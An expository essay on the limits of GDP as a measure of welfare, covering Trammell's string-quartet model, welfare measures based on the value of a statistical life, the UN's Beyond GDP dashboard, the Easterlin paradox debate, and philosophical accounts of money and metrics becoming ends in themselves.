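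In a simple version of his formula, c units of either good provide c / (1 + c) units of welfare, an amount that approaches 1 but never reaches it as c grows. The table starts with people having one unit of each good.

| Year | Food | Quartets | Food's share of spending | GDP growth | Welfare with quartets | Welfare with food alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50 percent | 3.0 percent | 1.00 | 0.50 |
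| 50 | 11.5 | 1.6 | 24 percent | 2.0 percent | 1.54 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 131.5 | 2.7 | 4 percent | 1.1 percent | 1.72 | 0.99 |

As food becomes plentiful, an extra meal is worth very little, so its price falls and people spend most of their money on music. GDP growth therefore falls towards 1 percent. Real GDP grows about sevenfold over the century. Without the quartets, it would have grown more than 130-fold, even though people would have had the same amount of food and no music.

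If everyone then stopped playing string quartets, real GDP would fall further. The economy would produce the same goods as one that never invented quartets, but its real GDP would be much lower. Real GDP therefore depends on the path an economy has taken as well as on what it now produces.

A government that wanted the highest possible GDP growth should ban string quartets. Maximising growth fails to maximise welfare here even though nobody works longer hours, breathes dirtier air or takes extra risk, and the statisticians make no mistake because they know every price and quantity.

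Most complaints about GDP concern what it mismeasures or leaves out, such as home cooking, free software and better quality. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* notes that $5.98 bought a gingham dress in 1922 but an all-silk one in 1928. A statistician who recorded only the price would miss the improvement.

Researchers at Stanford University are developing GDP-B, a measure meant to include free goods. They ask tens of thousands of people how much money they would need to give up a product (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Q&A*, 2025). If someone would need 30 dollars a month to stop using a free map, GDP-B counts that amount as a benefit, while GDP counts nothing. By this method, generative AI tools gave consumers benefits worth about 50 billion dollars in 2024, although the researchers saw no effect on GDP at the time.

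The method works less well for things people cannot live without, because people struggle to say whether healthcare is worth 1 million dollars to them or 10 million. It also misses harms to society, such as any political polarisation that social media might cause. Trammell thinks a perfect survey would solve the usual problem of valuing new goods, but would not help with the quartets. Even if statisticians value every good correctly, the quartets slow GDP growth because people's spending shifts towards a good whose output grows slowly.

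### Comparing countries and comparing futures

Trammell accepts that people in countries with a high GDP usually live better, and that GDP usually tracks prosperity within a country, both from one year to the next and over centuries. But he claims that it may be a poor guide to which of several possible technological futures would be best.

He imagines a list of goods that people could invent in order. If they stop after n goods, the economy's long-run growth rate is 5/n percent, which is 5 percent with one good, 2.5 percent with two and 1 percent with five. Each new good makes people better off but lowers GDP growth.

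Yet people in this world would find GDP very useful. At any given time, countries with a higher GDP could afford more of the goods that exist. Bad harvests would lower both GDP and welfare, and over the centuries both would rise. Economists could collect data for hundreds of years without discovering that a different technological path would have brought lower GDP and better lives, because they would see only one path. The strong correlation between GDP and welfare in existing data is therefore weaker evidence about which future to choose than it appears.

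The example depends on the output of new goods growing more slowly than that of old ones, and Trammell admits it "may seem rigged". Computer chips, for example, are newer than concerts, but their output has grown much faster. If the second good in the table grew by 10 percent a year instead of 1 percent, GDP growth would start at 7.5 percent and drift back towards 5 percent as people got all they wanted of the new good. GDP would then be higher in the world with the invention.

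He gives two reasons why new goods might often slow growth. First, if a fixed number of researchers have to improve more goods, each good gets fewer researchers and improves more slowly. Second, where producers learn mainly by making things, a new and expensive product may improve slowly at first because they make so little of it. Both effects seem plausible, but he does not measure them.

In another of his models, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, as digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* are now. People then spend their money on newer goods that are still scarce, so GDP growth stays constant forever even though the output of every good explodes. This answers the objection that the result depends on slow growth in new goods, but the model still requires a limit on what people can gain from each good and an endless supply of new ones.

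Trammell has shown that GDP growth can be a bad guide to the best future, but not how often it would be. To estimate that, he would need to know how likely each technological path is, and he says agreement on this seems nearly impossible. He judges that the link between GDP and prosperity is weak over periods of 20 years or more. A government choosing between two tax rates that would lead to much the same inventions can probably still rely on GDP, but it has less reason to rely on it when deciding which technologies to encourage.

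AI could widen the gap between GDP growth and welfare, because it may change which goods people invent as well as how fast they make them. Trammell thinks full automation could make GDP grow enormously faster, but he also sees a roughly one-in-two chance that growth never exceeds about ten times its current rate. Spending might shift to new goods that are slow to produce, or to things in fixed supply, such as natural beaches. If GDP grew slowly in such a world, he says, it would be absurd to conclude that AI had changed little.

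### Counting leisure, long life and inequality

Economists have proposed many broader measures since Kuznets's warnings in the 1930s. In *Beyond GDP?* (2016), Charles Jones and Pete Klenow combine consumption, leisure, mortality and inequality into one number. They ask, in effect, how much of their consumption people in the United States would have to lose before someone who did not know whose life they would have would consider the United States and another country equally good places to live.

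An invented case shows how much this can matter. Suppose that consumption in another country is 70 percent of the American level, but that people there live to 82 instead of 78. Assume that a year of life in the United States is worth six times a year's consumption, about the figure Jones uses in his work on AI, and that utility is logarithmic. Lifetime welfare in the other country is then

82 × (6 + log 0.7) = 463,

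compared with 78 × 6 = 468 in the United States. An American would lose the same amount of welfare if their consumption fell by about 7 percent, so the other country scores 93 percent. Four extra years of life make up for most of the difference in consumption.

Jones and Klenow find that welfare is highly correlated with GDP per person, but individual countries often differ a lot from the pattern. When compared by welfare instead of GDP per person, Western Europe is considerably closer to the United States, emerging Asia has caught up less, and many developing countries are further behind.

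*Multi‑dimensional Living Standards*, an OECD working paper, similarly measures changes in welfare over time by combining income with unemployment, longevity and inequality. Its measure grew faster than GDP because gains in longevity contributed almost as much as income growth did, although rising inequality reduced the total.

These indices improve on GDP for comparing countries, but they need assumptions about how much a year of life or an hour of leisure is worth. Jones and Klenow note in their appendix that their index describes a country in a single year. It can mislead when a country is changing fast, as China was after 1978, because it assumes that people will keep facing the current death rates at each age. Trammell's objection also applies to any index that includes real consumption, so string quartets would still lower measured growth if leisure and life expectancy were added to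 GDP.

### Inferring welfare from the value of life

Trammell and Jones try to avoid this problem by estimating welfare from what people will pay to avoid a risk of death. They start with the value of a statistical life (VSL), which economists estimate from choices about small risks. For example, if workers accept $1,370 less in pay to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the VSL is $13.7 million, which matches the US Department of Transportation's latest figure.

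People who die lose all the welfare they would have had in the rest of their lives. Call this W. The VSL is W converted into dollars:

VSL = W / (value of an extra dollar).

The VSL can therefore rise for two reasons. Life may have got better, or an extra dollar may have become worth less, because people are richer or because prices have risen. Interest rates help to separate the two. By Ramsey's condition, people save until the value of an extra dollar is falling by i − ρ a year, where i is the interest rate and ρ the discount rate. This gives the formula

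growth of W = growth of VSL + ρ − i.

All the figures can be in current dollars, so nobody has to decide how to average food and music. In principle, W includes anything that makes people want to go on living, such as new goods, cleaner air and political freedom. If string quartets made life better, people would pay more to avoid dying, and the formula would include that gain.

The figures in the table come from March 2026 slides that Trammell and Jones mark as preliminary and incomplete. All figures are for the United States, in percent per year. Trammell and Jones set ρ at 1 percent.

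| Period | Growth of VSL | Interest rate | Growth of lifetime welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 10.6 | 1.5 | 10.1 |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 1960–1970 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| 1970–1980 | 9.6 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4 | 4.9 | −0.5 |
| 1940–2024 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

Growth of 2.3 percent a year produces the sevenfold rise since 1940. The fivefold estimate assumes that the value of a statistical life rose in proportion to income. The usual method shows only a doubling because it assumes consumption growth of 2 percent a year and a utility function with a fixed ceiling.

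The method's result for 1980 to 2024 is a problem. A fall of 0.5 percent a year adds up to about 20 percent over those 44 years, which would mean that Americans' lives were much better in 1980 than in 2024. It would take strong evidence to establish this, because Americans now live longer and consume far more. The apparent fall might come from joining two sources. The values for 1940 to 1980 come from the economists Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn, while the value for 2024 comes from the Department of Transportation. Trammell notes in *Utility Growth and the VSL* that Costa and Kahn studied American men aged 18 to 30 with at least some high school education. If their method gives higher values than the department's, part of the fall after 1980 is an artefact, and the true gain since 1940 is larger than the slides show.

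The choice of interest rate matters even more. Trammell and Jones add one percentage point to the rate on US Treasury bills, because investors accept a lower return on an asset that is safe and easy to sell. Each further percentage point more than halves the total increase over 84 years. In a later version of the paper, they say that if the right rate were four points above the Treasury bill rate, lifetime welfare would have fallen by more than half since 1940 instead of rising greatly.

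The VSL is also controversial. Payson, Dwyer and Payson (2026) argue in *The True Value of, the Value of a Statistical Life* that taking the median of widely differing estimates creates an illusion of consensus. The formula uses only the growth of the VSL, so a steady bias would matter little, but errors that change from decade to decade would distort the result. The formula measures the right thing in theory, but its estimates are much too uncertain to guide government policy.

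### One index or many indicators

The United Nations has tried a different approach, which is to publish a dashboard of many measures side by side. The 31 indicators in the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026), which came out on 7 May, fall into four groups:

- Five indicators cover peace, human rights and respect for the planet, such as deaths in conflict and greenhouse gas emissions.
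- Fourteen cover current wellbeing, including household income, healthy life expectancy, loneliness and satisfaction with life.
- Six cover equity, such as the share of wealth that the richest 1 percent own.
- Six cover what a society passes on to the future, from buildings and natural resources to trust between people.

Many countries already collect the data for nearly half of the indicators, because these come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Others, such as a full account of natural resources, need methods that statisticians are still developing. Several indicators are also two to four years out of date when published, whereas governments get new GDP figures every quarter.

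The group also wanted a few headline measures that governments could report next to GDP, but its members could not agree on any. They describe one possible measure that would adjust household income according to how equally a country shares it, and another that would also reduce a country's score if its health, environment or other results fell below a benchmark such as the median. Researchers have estimates of how much income people would give up for longer lives, but they do not yet have the figures they need for several other dimensions.

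Indexes can rank countries differently because combining several good things into one score requires choosing how much each is worth relative to the others. Suppose country A scores 80 for income and 60 for health, while country B scores 65 and 78. With equal weights, B leads by 71.5 to 70. If income counts for 60 percent, A leads by 72 to 70.2. Someone who sees only the final ranking cannot tell that it depends on the choice of weights.

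Experts can set the weights in several ways. The UN's Human Development Index gives equal weight to income, education and health, a choice the group calls transparent but essentially arbitrary. Statistical techniques can derive weights from patterns in the data, but these do not show what people care about. Asking experts or the public makes the value judgements more visible, though the answers depend on who takes part and how the question is asked. Jones and Klenow's index tries to use people's own preferences, but these are hard to measure and differ between people.

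A dashboard avoids these problems by leaving A and B unranked. Avinash Collis, who works on GDP-B, compares it to a car's dashboard, which shows the driver speed and fuel separately. The comparison is limited because a driver who trades fuel for speed usually knows where the car is going, whereas governments constantly have to choose between higher incomes and better health, and disagree about the goal.

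A government with a dashboard therefore still uses weights, but it may never write them down. Suppose a transport ministry refuses to build safer crossings that would save a life for every 1 million pounds, while a health ministry pays 3 million pounds for each life it saves. Moving 3 million pounds from health to transport would save two more lives at no extra cost. Ministers could see this if they used a common value for saving a life, but not from a table of 31 indicators.

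People the group consulted warned that too much complexity could leave GDP as the default. They also advised against indicators that are politically sensitive or rest on disputed methods. The group concedes that earlier alternatives had little influence on policy, partly because GDP is simple and governments have written it into their laws and budgets. *Progressing Beyond GDP* (Samans, Ben Rouin and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the UN Economist Network published two months earlier, instead proposes a living standards index and a single headline measure of sustainable development. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, defends GDP as an imperfect but very reliable baseline that reflects many other things people care about. The international comparisons by Jones and Klenow support this defence up to a point, but they provide little evidence about the choice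 between technological futures.

The experts' report does not bind any government. The plan was to present it to member states during the General Assembly's 2025–2026 session, after which governments would negotiate common standards. The group asks countries to set up their own dashboards by 2027, and the UN to publish a yearly report on all countries starting that year. The group also suggests a scientific committee to continue work on the headline measures. It wants governments to use the results in budgets and cost-benefit analysis, which it says New Zealand, Italy and others have begun to do.

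A single index is most useful for holding a government to account, provided its publisher also shows how the ranking changes under other weights. But it gives the government one number to manipulate. A dashboard is more useful for finding out what has gone wrong. Neither would settle the string quartet case, because the dashboard's income figure has the same fault as GDP, and its life satisfaction question might or might not capture the music's benefit. Trammell doubts that any one measure will suit every purpose. He suggests tracking energy use to measure how fast humanity is using up the universe's resources, and using an improved version of the VSL method to measure how well off people are becoming.

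## What people want from growth and what it has delivered

Economists who estimate the value of a statistical life start from what people choose, such as the extra pay they accept for a dangerous job. Researchers can also ask people what they would choose, or ask how they feel and see what correlates with feeling better. These methods may give conflicting answers. An accountant might take a promotion, tell an interviewer that she would rather have had the free time, and feel the same with either one.

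Each method has a weakness. People who make real choices have something to lose, but they may misjudge the results, and they can choose only from what is on offer. No worker can decide alone to live in a country with cleaner air and lower wages. An interviewer can describe such a country, but people lose nothing if they answer a hypothetical question wrongly. Reports of feelings show how things turned out, but we can use them to judge whether people got what they wanted only if they wanted to feel good.

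### Whether people choose what they think will make them happiest

Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones tested that last condition in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012). They gave Americans pairs of options and asked which they would choose and which would make them happier. In one pair, a job paid 80,000 dollars and left time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while the other paid 140,000 dollars and left time for only six. Expected happiness explained about 80 percent of choices, according to Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*

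The exceptions followed a pattern. When one option offered more money, people were more likely to choose it than to expect it to make them happier. Their choices also depended on how they expected each option to affect their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status, even after controlling for expected happiness. A father who gives up sleep for years to pay for his daughter's education is not necessarily making a mistake, even if it never makes him happier.

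These choices were hypothetical, but Benjamin and colleagues later surveyed more than 500 medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train. The students' real rankings gave features such as prestige a different weight than rankings based on expected happiness would have. Expected life satisfaction matched their choices more closely than expected happiness did.

In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Nichole Szembrot asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between slightly more of one good thing and slightly more of another. They used the answers to estimate how much weight people give to 136 aspects of a good life. Family, health, security, personal values, freedom, happiness and life satisfaction all got high weights. A growing economy can pay for better medicine and larger savings, but it may do little for family life if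 the growth comes from parents having to work longer hours.

### Easterlin and his critics

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin found that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that the country's average happiness had shown little lasting change as incomes grew. *The Easterlin Paradox* (Easterlin and O'Connor, 2022) defines the paradox more generally as the finding that richer people and richer countries are happier at any one time, but happiness does not rise in step with income over time. Happiness here means how people judge their lives as a whole, for example on a ladder from 0 for the worst possible life to 10 for the best.

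Easterlin's main explanation is relative income. Someone who gets a raise moves ahead of their neighbours, but when the whole economy grows, the neighbours get richer too. People may also raise their standards as their own lives improve, and growth may bring pollution or congestion that offsets its benefits.

Since about 2010, Easterlin and his co-authors have insisted that the paradox concerns long-run trends. O'Connor (2026), in an article also called *The Easterlin Paradox*, explains that happiness usually falls in a recession and recovers along with output. Suppose average life satisfaction drops from 7 to 6.5 in a slump and returns to 7 five years later. Surveys that began at the bottom would make it look as if growth had raised satisfaction by half a point, while surveys of the whole cycle would show no gain. O'Connor therefore wants at least ten years of data, preferably covering a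 full business cycle. Easterlin and O'Connor also treat 13 formerly communist countries separately, because surveys there began only after the collapse and mostly recorded the recovery.

In the best-known reply, *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008), Stevenson and Wolfers argue that early studies compared too few countries, often with similar incomes, and treated a lack of evidence that growth had an effect as evidence that it had none. After allowing for changes in the survey questions, they found that satisfaction had risen in Japan, which had been a standard example of growth without happiness.

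Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers (2010), in *Subjective Well-Being, Income, Economic Development and Growth*, estimated the same relationship in several ways. The table shows how many standard deviations life satisfaction rises when income becomes about 2.7 times as large (an increase of 1 in its natural logarithm).

| Comparison | Rise in satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Richer and poorer people in the same country | 0.3 to 0.5 |
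| Richer and poorer countries | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| The same country over time, World Values Survey | 0.51 |
| The same country over time, Eurobarometer | 0.17 |
| First and last survey in each country, about 11 years apart, World Values Survey | 0.47 |
| One decade and the next, Eurobarometer | 0.28 |

Sacks and colleagues use the first two rows to test whether relative income matters. Suppose a person's satisfaction depends on

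a × log(income) + r × log(income / average income).

When only one person's income rises, they gain from both terms. When everyone's income rises in proportion, the ratio in the second term stays the same, so people gain only from the first. Comparing people within a country therefore measures a + r, while comparing countries measures a. If people cared only about their relative position, a would be zero and people in rich countries would be no more satisfied than people in poor ones. The two slopes are similar, so Sacks and colleagues conclude that relative income matters little, if at all.

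Their ranges allow for a larger r. If the true figures were 0.5 within countries and 0.3 between them, r would be 0.2, and a raise that everyone got through growth would give each person only three fifths of the satisfaction they would get if they alone received it. Sacks and colleagues got the range for people in the same country by raising the unadjusted estimates, which were between about 0.2 and 0.3, by 80 percent because part of anyone's income in a given month is temporary.

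Rich countries may also be more satisfied for reasons other than income. O'Connor points out that north-western Europe industrialised early and also introduced social insurance and worker protections early. The comparisons over time are a better test of growth, but they are the least precise. Without Russia, Hungary, Slovenia and South Korea, the 0.47 in the table falls to 0.26, with a standard error of 0.15, which is too uncertain to rule out zero.

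### Why both sides can claim support

Life satisfaction in these comparisons rises with the logarithm of income, so a 20% increase has the same effect whether it takes income from 500 to 600 dollars a year or from 50,000 to 60,000. *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026) finds that doubling a person's income goes with a rise of about 0.3 points on the ladder, other things equal.

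| Income rises from | To | Gain in points | Gain per extra 1,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.28 | 0.028 |
| 20,000 | 40,000 | 0.28 | 0.014 |
| 40,000 | 80,000 | 0.28 | 0.007 |

Defenders of growth can say that the gains never stop, while critics can say that an extra 1,000 dollars does four times as much for someone with 10,000 dollars as for someone with 40,000. Critics can also say that a country growing at 2 percent a year takes 35 years to gain each 0.28 points.

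Much of the dispute is about how to describe the same number. O'Connor writes that even on the largest estimate, growing one percentage point faster would take about 100 years to raise average happiness by one point. Over that century, the extra growth would make income about 2.7 times as large as it would otherwise have been. In a simple comparison between countries whose incomes differ by that much, Oparina and colleagues find a smaller difference in happiness, 0.6 points. O'Connor does not accept the one-point effect, because it comes from the largest of several estimates. But if it were correct, the relationship between income and happiness would be roughly the one that critics of the paradox claim.

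Such an effect would be hard to see in ten years of data. If the true figure is 0.6, two countries whose growth rates differ by one percentage point will be only 0.06 points further apart after a decade. The standard error of a typical US survey in Prati and Senik's collection is about 0.05 points. Studies of many countries can average out some of this noise, but finding no significant effect over ten years is still only weak evidence that growth has no effect.

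O'Connor separately objects that the logarithm does not describe growth over time. If it did, poor countries should gain the most from each extra dollar. But Easterlin and O'Connor found a weaker relationship between growth and life satisfaction in 71 less developed countries than in developed ones, and neither relationship was statistically significant. In India, life satisfaction stagnated while the economy grew quickly.

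### The latest surveys

Oparina and colleagues reach a different conclusion about poor countries. They used Gallup polls from more than 150 countries between 2009 and 2019. In low-income countries, they found that rising income goes with rising wellbeing, whether or not they control for social conditions such as health and having people to rely on. In rich countries, income has no significant effect of its own once they control for these conditions. O'Connor classes their estimates for poor countries as short-run. Oparina and colleagues also warn, in the Economics Observatory's *Does getting richer make people happier?*, that ten years is a short time for studying trends.

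The result for rich countries does not prove that growth is useless there. If growth pays for hospitals and good health makes people more satisfied, comparing countries with equally healthy populations leaves out that benefit. If growth were purely a means, we would expect this result. But good health may also help economies grow, and a government might improve health without more growth. Oparina and colleagues say they cannot easily tell whether growth improves health or health improves growth.

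The Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026* finds that between 2006–2010 and 2023–2025, happiness rose significantly in 79 of the 136 countries it ranks and fell significantly in 41. This shows that a country's happiness can change, but not that growth changed it, because most economies grew over the period. O'Connor makes the same point about earlier studies, and argues that researchers need to ask whether happiness rose more in countries that grew faster.

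Income is not the only influence on happiness. Costa Rica ranks fourth and the much richer United States 23rd, according to SDSN's summary of the *World Happiness Report 2026*. Young people in North America and Western Europe are much less happy than young people there were 15 years ago, according to the report's executive summary (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026).

Prati and Senik question whether scores from different decades mean the same thing. In 1959 Americans placed their lives at an average of 6.58 on the ladder. In 1964 they gave an average of 6.81, but rated their lives five years earlier at only 5.92. They remembered an improvement of 0.89, while the average score had risen by only 0.23. Prati and Senik suggest that as the best possible life got better, people graded more strictly, so a 7 in 1964 stood for a better life than a 7 in 1959.

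To correct for this, they first allow for faulty memory. People in an online survey remembered their life satisfaction two weeks earlier as 0.12 points lower than they had rated it at the time. That leaves a gap of 6.58 − 5.92 − 0.12 = 0.54 points between the 1959 score and the later memory of it. If the whole scale shifted by that much, the 1964 score becomes 7.35 on the 1959 scale. Repeating the correction up to 2008 roughly doubles Americans' satisfaction. If the scale stretched instead, satisfaction rose about 2.5 times, in parallel with GDP per person.

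The same answers also fit Easterlin's view that people adapted and felt no better. People may remember that their homes used to be smaller and conclude that they must have been less satisfied then. Prati and Senik concede that nobody has yet separated the two explanations, so their figures show the gain in satisfaction that growth could have produced if people adapted in how they grade their satisfaction and not in how they feel.

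### Whether money stops mattering

Kahneman and Deaton reported in 2010 that people's daily mood stops improving above an income of about $75,000 a year. Killingsworth found no such limit in his phone survey. He and Kahneman then reanalysed his data, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator.

Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) found in *Income and emotional well-being* that happiness levels off at higher incomes only among the least happy 15 to 20 percent of people. At the 15th percentile of happiness, it rose by 1.90 points for each unit of log income up to 100,000 dollars, and by a statistically insignificant 0.34 points above that. At the 30th percentile, the increase was similar below and above 100,000 dollars, at 1.33 and 1.21 points. Among the happiest 30 percent, happiness rose faster above 100,000 dollars than below it, though the difference was clearly significant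 only nearer the top of that group.

Kahneman and Deaton missed this because they used yes-or-no questions, such as whether people had smiled a lot the day before. High earners gave 89 percent of the possible positive answers, so the questions in effect measured unhappiness and could not distinguish contented people from delighted ones. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that a higher income relieves some kinds of misery, but that after a point the misery that remains is the kind money does little to help, such as bereavement or depression.

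These differences are small. Typical happiness at incomes of 15,000 and 250,000 dollars differs by about five points on a 100-point scale. In the 2010 data, a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as a weekend, and less than a third as much as a headache. The study also compares different people at one time, so it does not show what happens when a whole country's economy grows.

### Mill, Keynes and having enough

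If extra income does less and less for people, they might decide they have enough. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill welcomed this prospect in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). He thought the "stationary state" that earlier economists had dreaded, in which wealth and population stop growing, could be an improvement, provided people limited the size of their families and shared wealth more equally. Marglin, in *What if There Were No Ecological Limits to Growth?*, quotes Mill's view that only "backward countries" still needed more production.

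In Mill's ideal society, nobody is poor, nobody wants to be richer, and nobody fears that others will push them back by trying to get ahead. The last condition addresses Hobbes's problem that people can safely stop accumulating only if their rivals do too. Mill wanted invention to continue, but he hoped better machines would shorten the working day instead of adding to output.

Keynes made a similar forecast in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930). He expected people in advanced countries to be four to eight times richer within a century, and thought a 15-hour week might be enough to satisfy their desire for some work. He granted that the desire to feel superior to others might have no limit, but thought people would soon satisfy the needs they feel regardless of what others have. He wrote that they would then "value ends above means".

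He was roughly right about incomes but not about hours. According to the Penn World Table, a database of national accounts, the average German worker worked about 2,400 hours in 1950 and 1,350 in 2017. The American average fell from about 2,000 hours to just under 1,800. Spread over 52 weeks, the later figures are about 26 hours a week for Germans and 34 for Americans, and they include many part-time workers.

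People could in principle have made the choice Keynes expected. Suppose that people worked 48 hours a week in 1930 and that an hour of work now produces six times as much. Fifteen hours would then produce nearly twice the old weekly output.

Whether they should have made it depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. In the earlier example of a 40-hour week, a γ of 2 would cut the best week to about 19 hours once output per hour had risen sixfold, which is close to Keynes's figure. A γ of 1, which gives the same logarithmic curve as the happiness surveys, would leave it at 40. If those surveys capture what people want, we should expect long hours and can't conclude from them that anyone has made a mistake.

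Other explanations are less favourable to growth. If people work to keep up with their neighbours, two families might each prefer that both worked 30 hours a week, but each will work 40 for fear of falling behind. Growth then fails to give them what they want. Stevenson and Wolfers describe the economist Richard Layard's proposal to tax income or consumption more heavily because each person's extra work makes others feel poorer. Marglin doubts that this is the full explanation, because people spend more and more on things like health care, which they want regardless of what their neighbours have.

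New wants can also keep people working. A household with twice the income of 1930 could not buy a hip replacement or most modern medicines, and someone who works longer to afford them is getting something valuable. But people may get used to each improvement and need another. In a 2005 survey that Marglin cites, investors with at least $10 million said they needed a median of $18.1 million to feel financially secure. If the amount they think they need keeps rising with their wealth, more wealth will not make them feel secure. Marglin objects to comparing this to an addiction because smokers do not usually encourage their children to smoke.

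He gives more weight to the idea that people misjudge the burdens of getting richer. Kahneman and colleagues argue that people picture how the rich live and overlook the extra work, commuting and stress. Marglin finds a fuller account of this mistake in Adam Smith's story of a poor man's son, who spends his life flattering people he despises to gain a comfort no better than the contentment he gave up. If such mistakes are common, people's choice of long hours is poor evidence that they want what their earnings buy.

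People may also work because they like it. This would help explain why a well-paid surgeon stays on at 70, but it is a less convincing explanation for someone who packs boxes. If people do work for this reason, it would mean that Keynes underestimated the appeal of work rather than that growth had failed.

Finally, the gains that could have paid for a shorter week may have gone to people other than those who would have chosen one. A worker whose hourly pay has only tripled since 1930 would earn slightly less from a 15-hour week now than from a 48-hour week then. Marglin notes that American chief executives earned about 20 times as much as the average worker half a century ago, and more recently nearly 300 times as much.

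Even workers who can afford more free time may be unable to choose it. Few employers offer a 15-hour week at the same hourly pay, and a worker who wants longer holidays may need a union or a change in the law to get them. Germans worked more than Americans in 1950 and now work about a quarter less, so a lasting difference in national taste is unlikely to explain the gap.

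## How a means becomes an end

People who could afford a shorter working week may also keep working the same hours because they have come to want money for its own sake. That change happens in a person's mind, but a society can come to pursue growth for its own sake in other ways. Its institutions may adopt a measure such as GDP and forget why they chose it. Or the people who care most about growth may come to own most of the wealth, even if nobody changes their mind.

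### Wanting money for itself

Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, so the love of money was a difficult case for him. Money, he wrote, is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles. People want it for what it buys, but they associate it so strongly with those things that many come to want it for itself. He added that the desire to possess money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing while the desires that money once served fade.

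Mill answered that money has then become part of the person's happiness, like music or health. He was glad that people can acquire new ends this way, because life would offer little happiness if they could enjoy only what they wanted at first. He thought people come to love virtue by the same process. But he approved of the love of money only up to the point where it does the general happiness more harm than good, because it often makes people harmful to others, while virtue benefits everyone.

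G. E. Moore mocked this argument in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, so Moore asked whether coins could literally be part of a pleasant feeling. Mill might reply that the pleasure of owning the coins is the part of happiness he meant, but then the coins look like a means to that pleasure again. Moore also accused Mill, rightly it seems, of confusing what people desire with what is desirable.

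Mill distinguished desire from habit. A shopkeeper who has saved for forty years may go on saving in retirement without wanting the money or enjoying it. Habit, caution and love of money look alike to an observer, and Carroll's model of rich savers, which puts wealth into the utility function, cannot be used to distinguish them. One test would be to offer savers a guaranteed lifetime supply of everything their fortune could bring them, including security and influence, in exchange for the fortune. People who want money only as a means should accept, and a miser would refuse.

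The German sociologist Georg Simmel thought that losing sight of the end is often useful. In *The Philosophy of Money*, he argues that people have limited attention, so they reach a distant goal best by treating the next step as if it were the goal. A medical student who thought about her future patients throughout every chemistry lecture would learn less chemistry. As an economy becomes more complicated, reaching a goal takes more steps, and people may stop thinking about the final purpose at all.

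Money is Simmel's most extreme example of a means becoming an end. It has no particular use, so it suits any purpose at any time, and he thought people crave it more as the range of things it can buy grows. It also has no hidden qualities, so it cannot disappoint its owner as a new house can by turning out to be damp. Simmel's miser gives up everything money could buy and loves the money itself, as people love someone they admire and are happy just that the person exists.

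Simmel claims that money becomes the ultimate purpose for "most people", but his examples can't support so broad a claim. He draws them from history and everyday life, such as the ancient Greeks, whose farming economy he thought kept means and ends closer together. The Germans in the cash experiment saved some of the money but also saw more of their friends, so money does not seem to have become their goal.

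Keynes was less tolerant than Mill. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, he called the love of money as a possession "a somewhat disgusting morbidity", and contrasted it with the love of money as a means to enjoying life. He expected people to admit this once society no longer needed them to accumulate wealth. For at least another hundred years, though, he thought they would have to pretend that avarice was good, because it was useful. If he was right, the love of money can be bad for the people who have it and still make later generations rich.

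He also described a "purposive" man who does not love his cat, only its kittens' kittens. This man differs from the miser because nothing he owns counts as an end. Keynes compared him to a tailor in the children's novel *Sylvie and Bruno*, whose customer offers every year to double the debt if the tailor will wait another year. The tailor always agrees, so he never collects the money.

Whether the love of money is a mistake depends partly on what the person believes. The wealthy investors who thought they needed still more to feel secure may have been wrong about what the money would do for them. But someone who would refuse the exchange above, and who enjoys watching the balance grow, has acquired a new end. Mill is a better guide to this person than Keynes, because he asks how happy the money makes its owner and how much it harms everyone else. He weakens his case by including people who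 only think money would make them happy, since they are still mistaken about a means.

### When a metric replaces the values behind it

In Mill's account, people come to love money through their own experience of what it brings. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how they can instead take over an end from an institution. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, says that value capture happens when three conditions hold:

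- A person or group has rich, subtle or still unformed values.
- Their surroundings offer them an explicit version of some value, usually a simplified or numerical one.
- That version comes to dominate their decisions without their adapting it to their own circumstances.

Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes Nguyen's shorter description of value capture, in which "the simplified version takes over". His first example is a couple who spoiled a European holiday with friends by skipping the opera and cancelling dinners to meet the step targets on their fitness trackers.

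His main example comes from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Some schools used to specialise in corporate law and others in research or social activism, so applicants had to think about what kind of legal career they wanted. After a magazine began to rank the schools, most applicants seemed to want whichever school ranked highest. The schools changed too, but they had to care about their rank whatever their values were, because they lost donations and applicants when it fell. Nguyen therefore treats the schools as responding to incentives and the students as captured.

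His economic example is the Human Development Index. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whom Nguyen cites, its makers published it with a long report warning that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and worked hard to climb the ranking, although no concrete reward depended on it. A higher rank might still win ministers praise from voters or respect abroad. If so, they were responding to incentives, as the law schools were. To show capture, we would need to find ministers who preferred a higher rank to better lives for their citizens, even when nobody else would notice either improvement.

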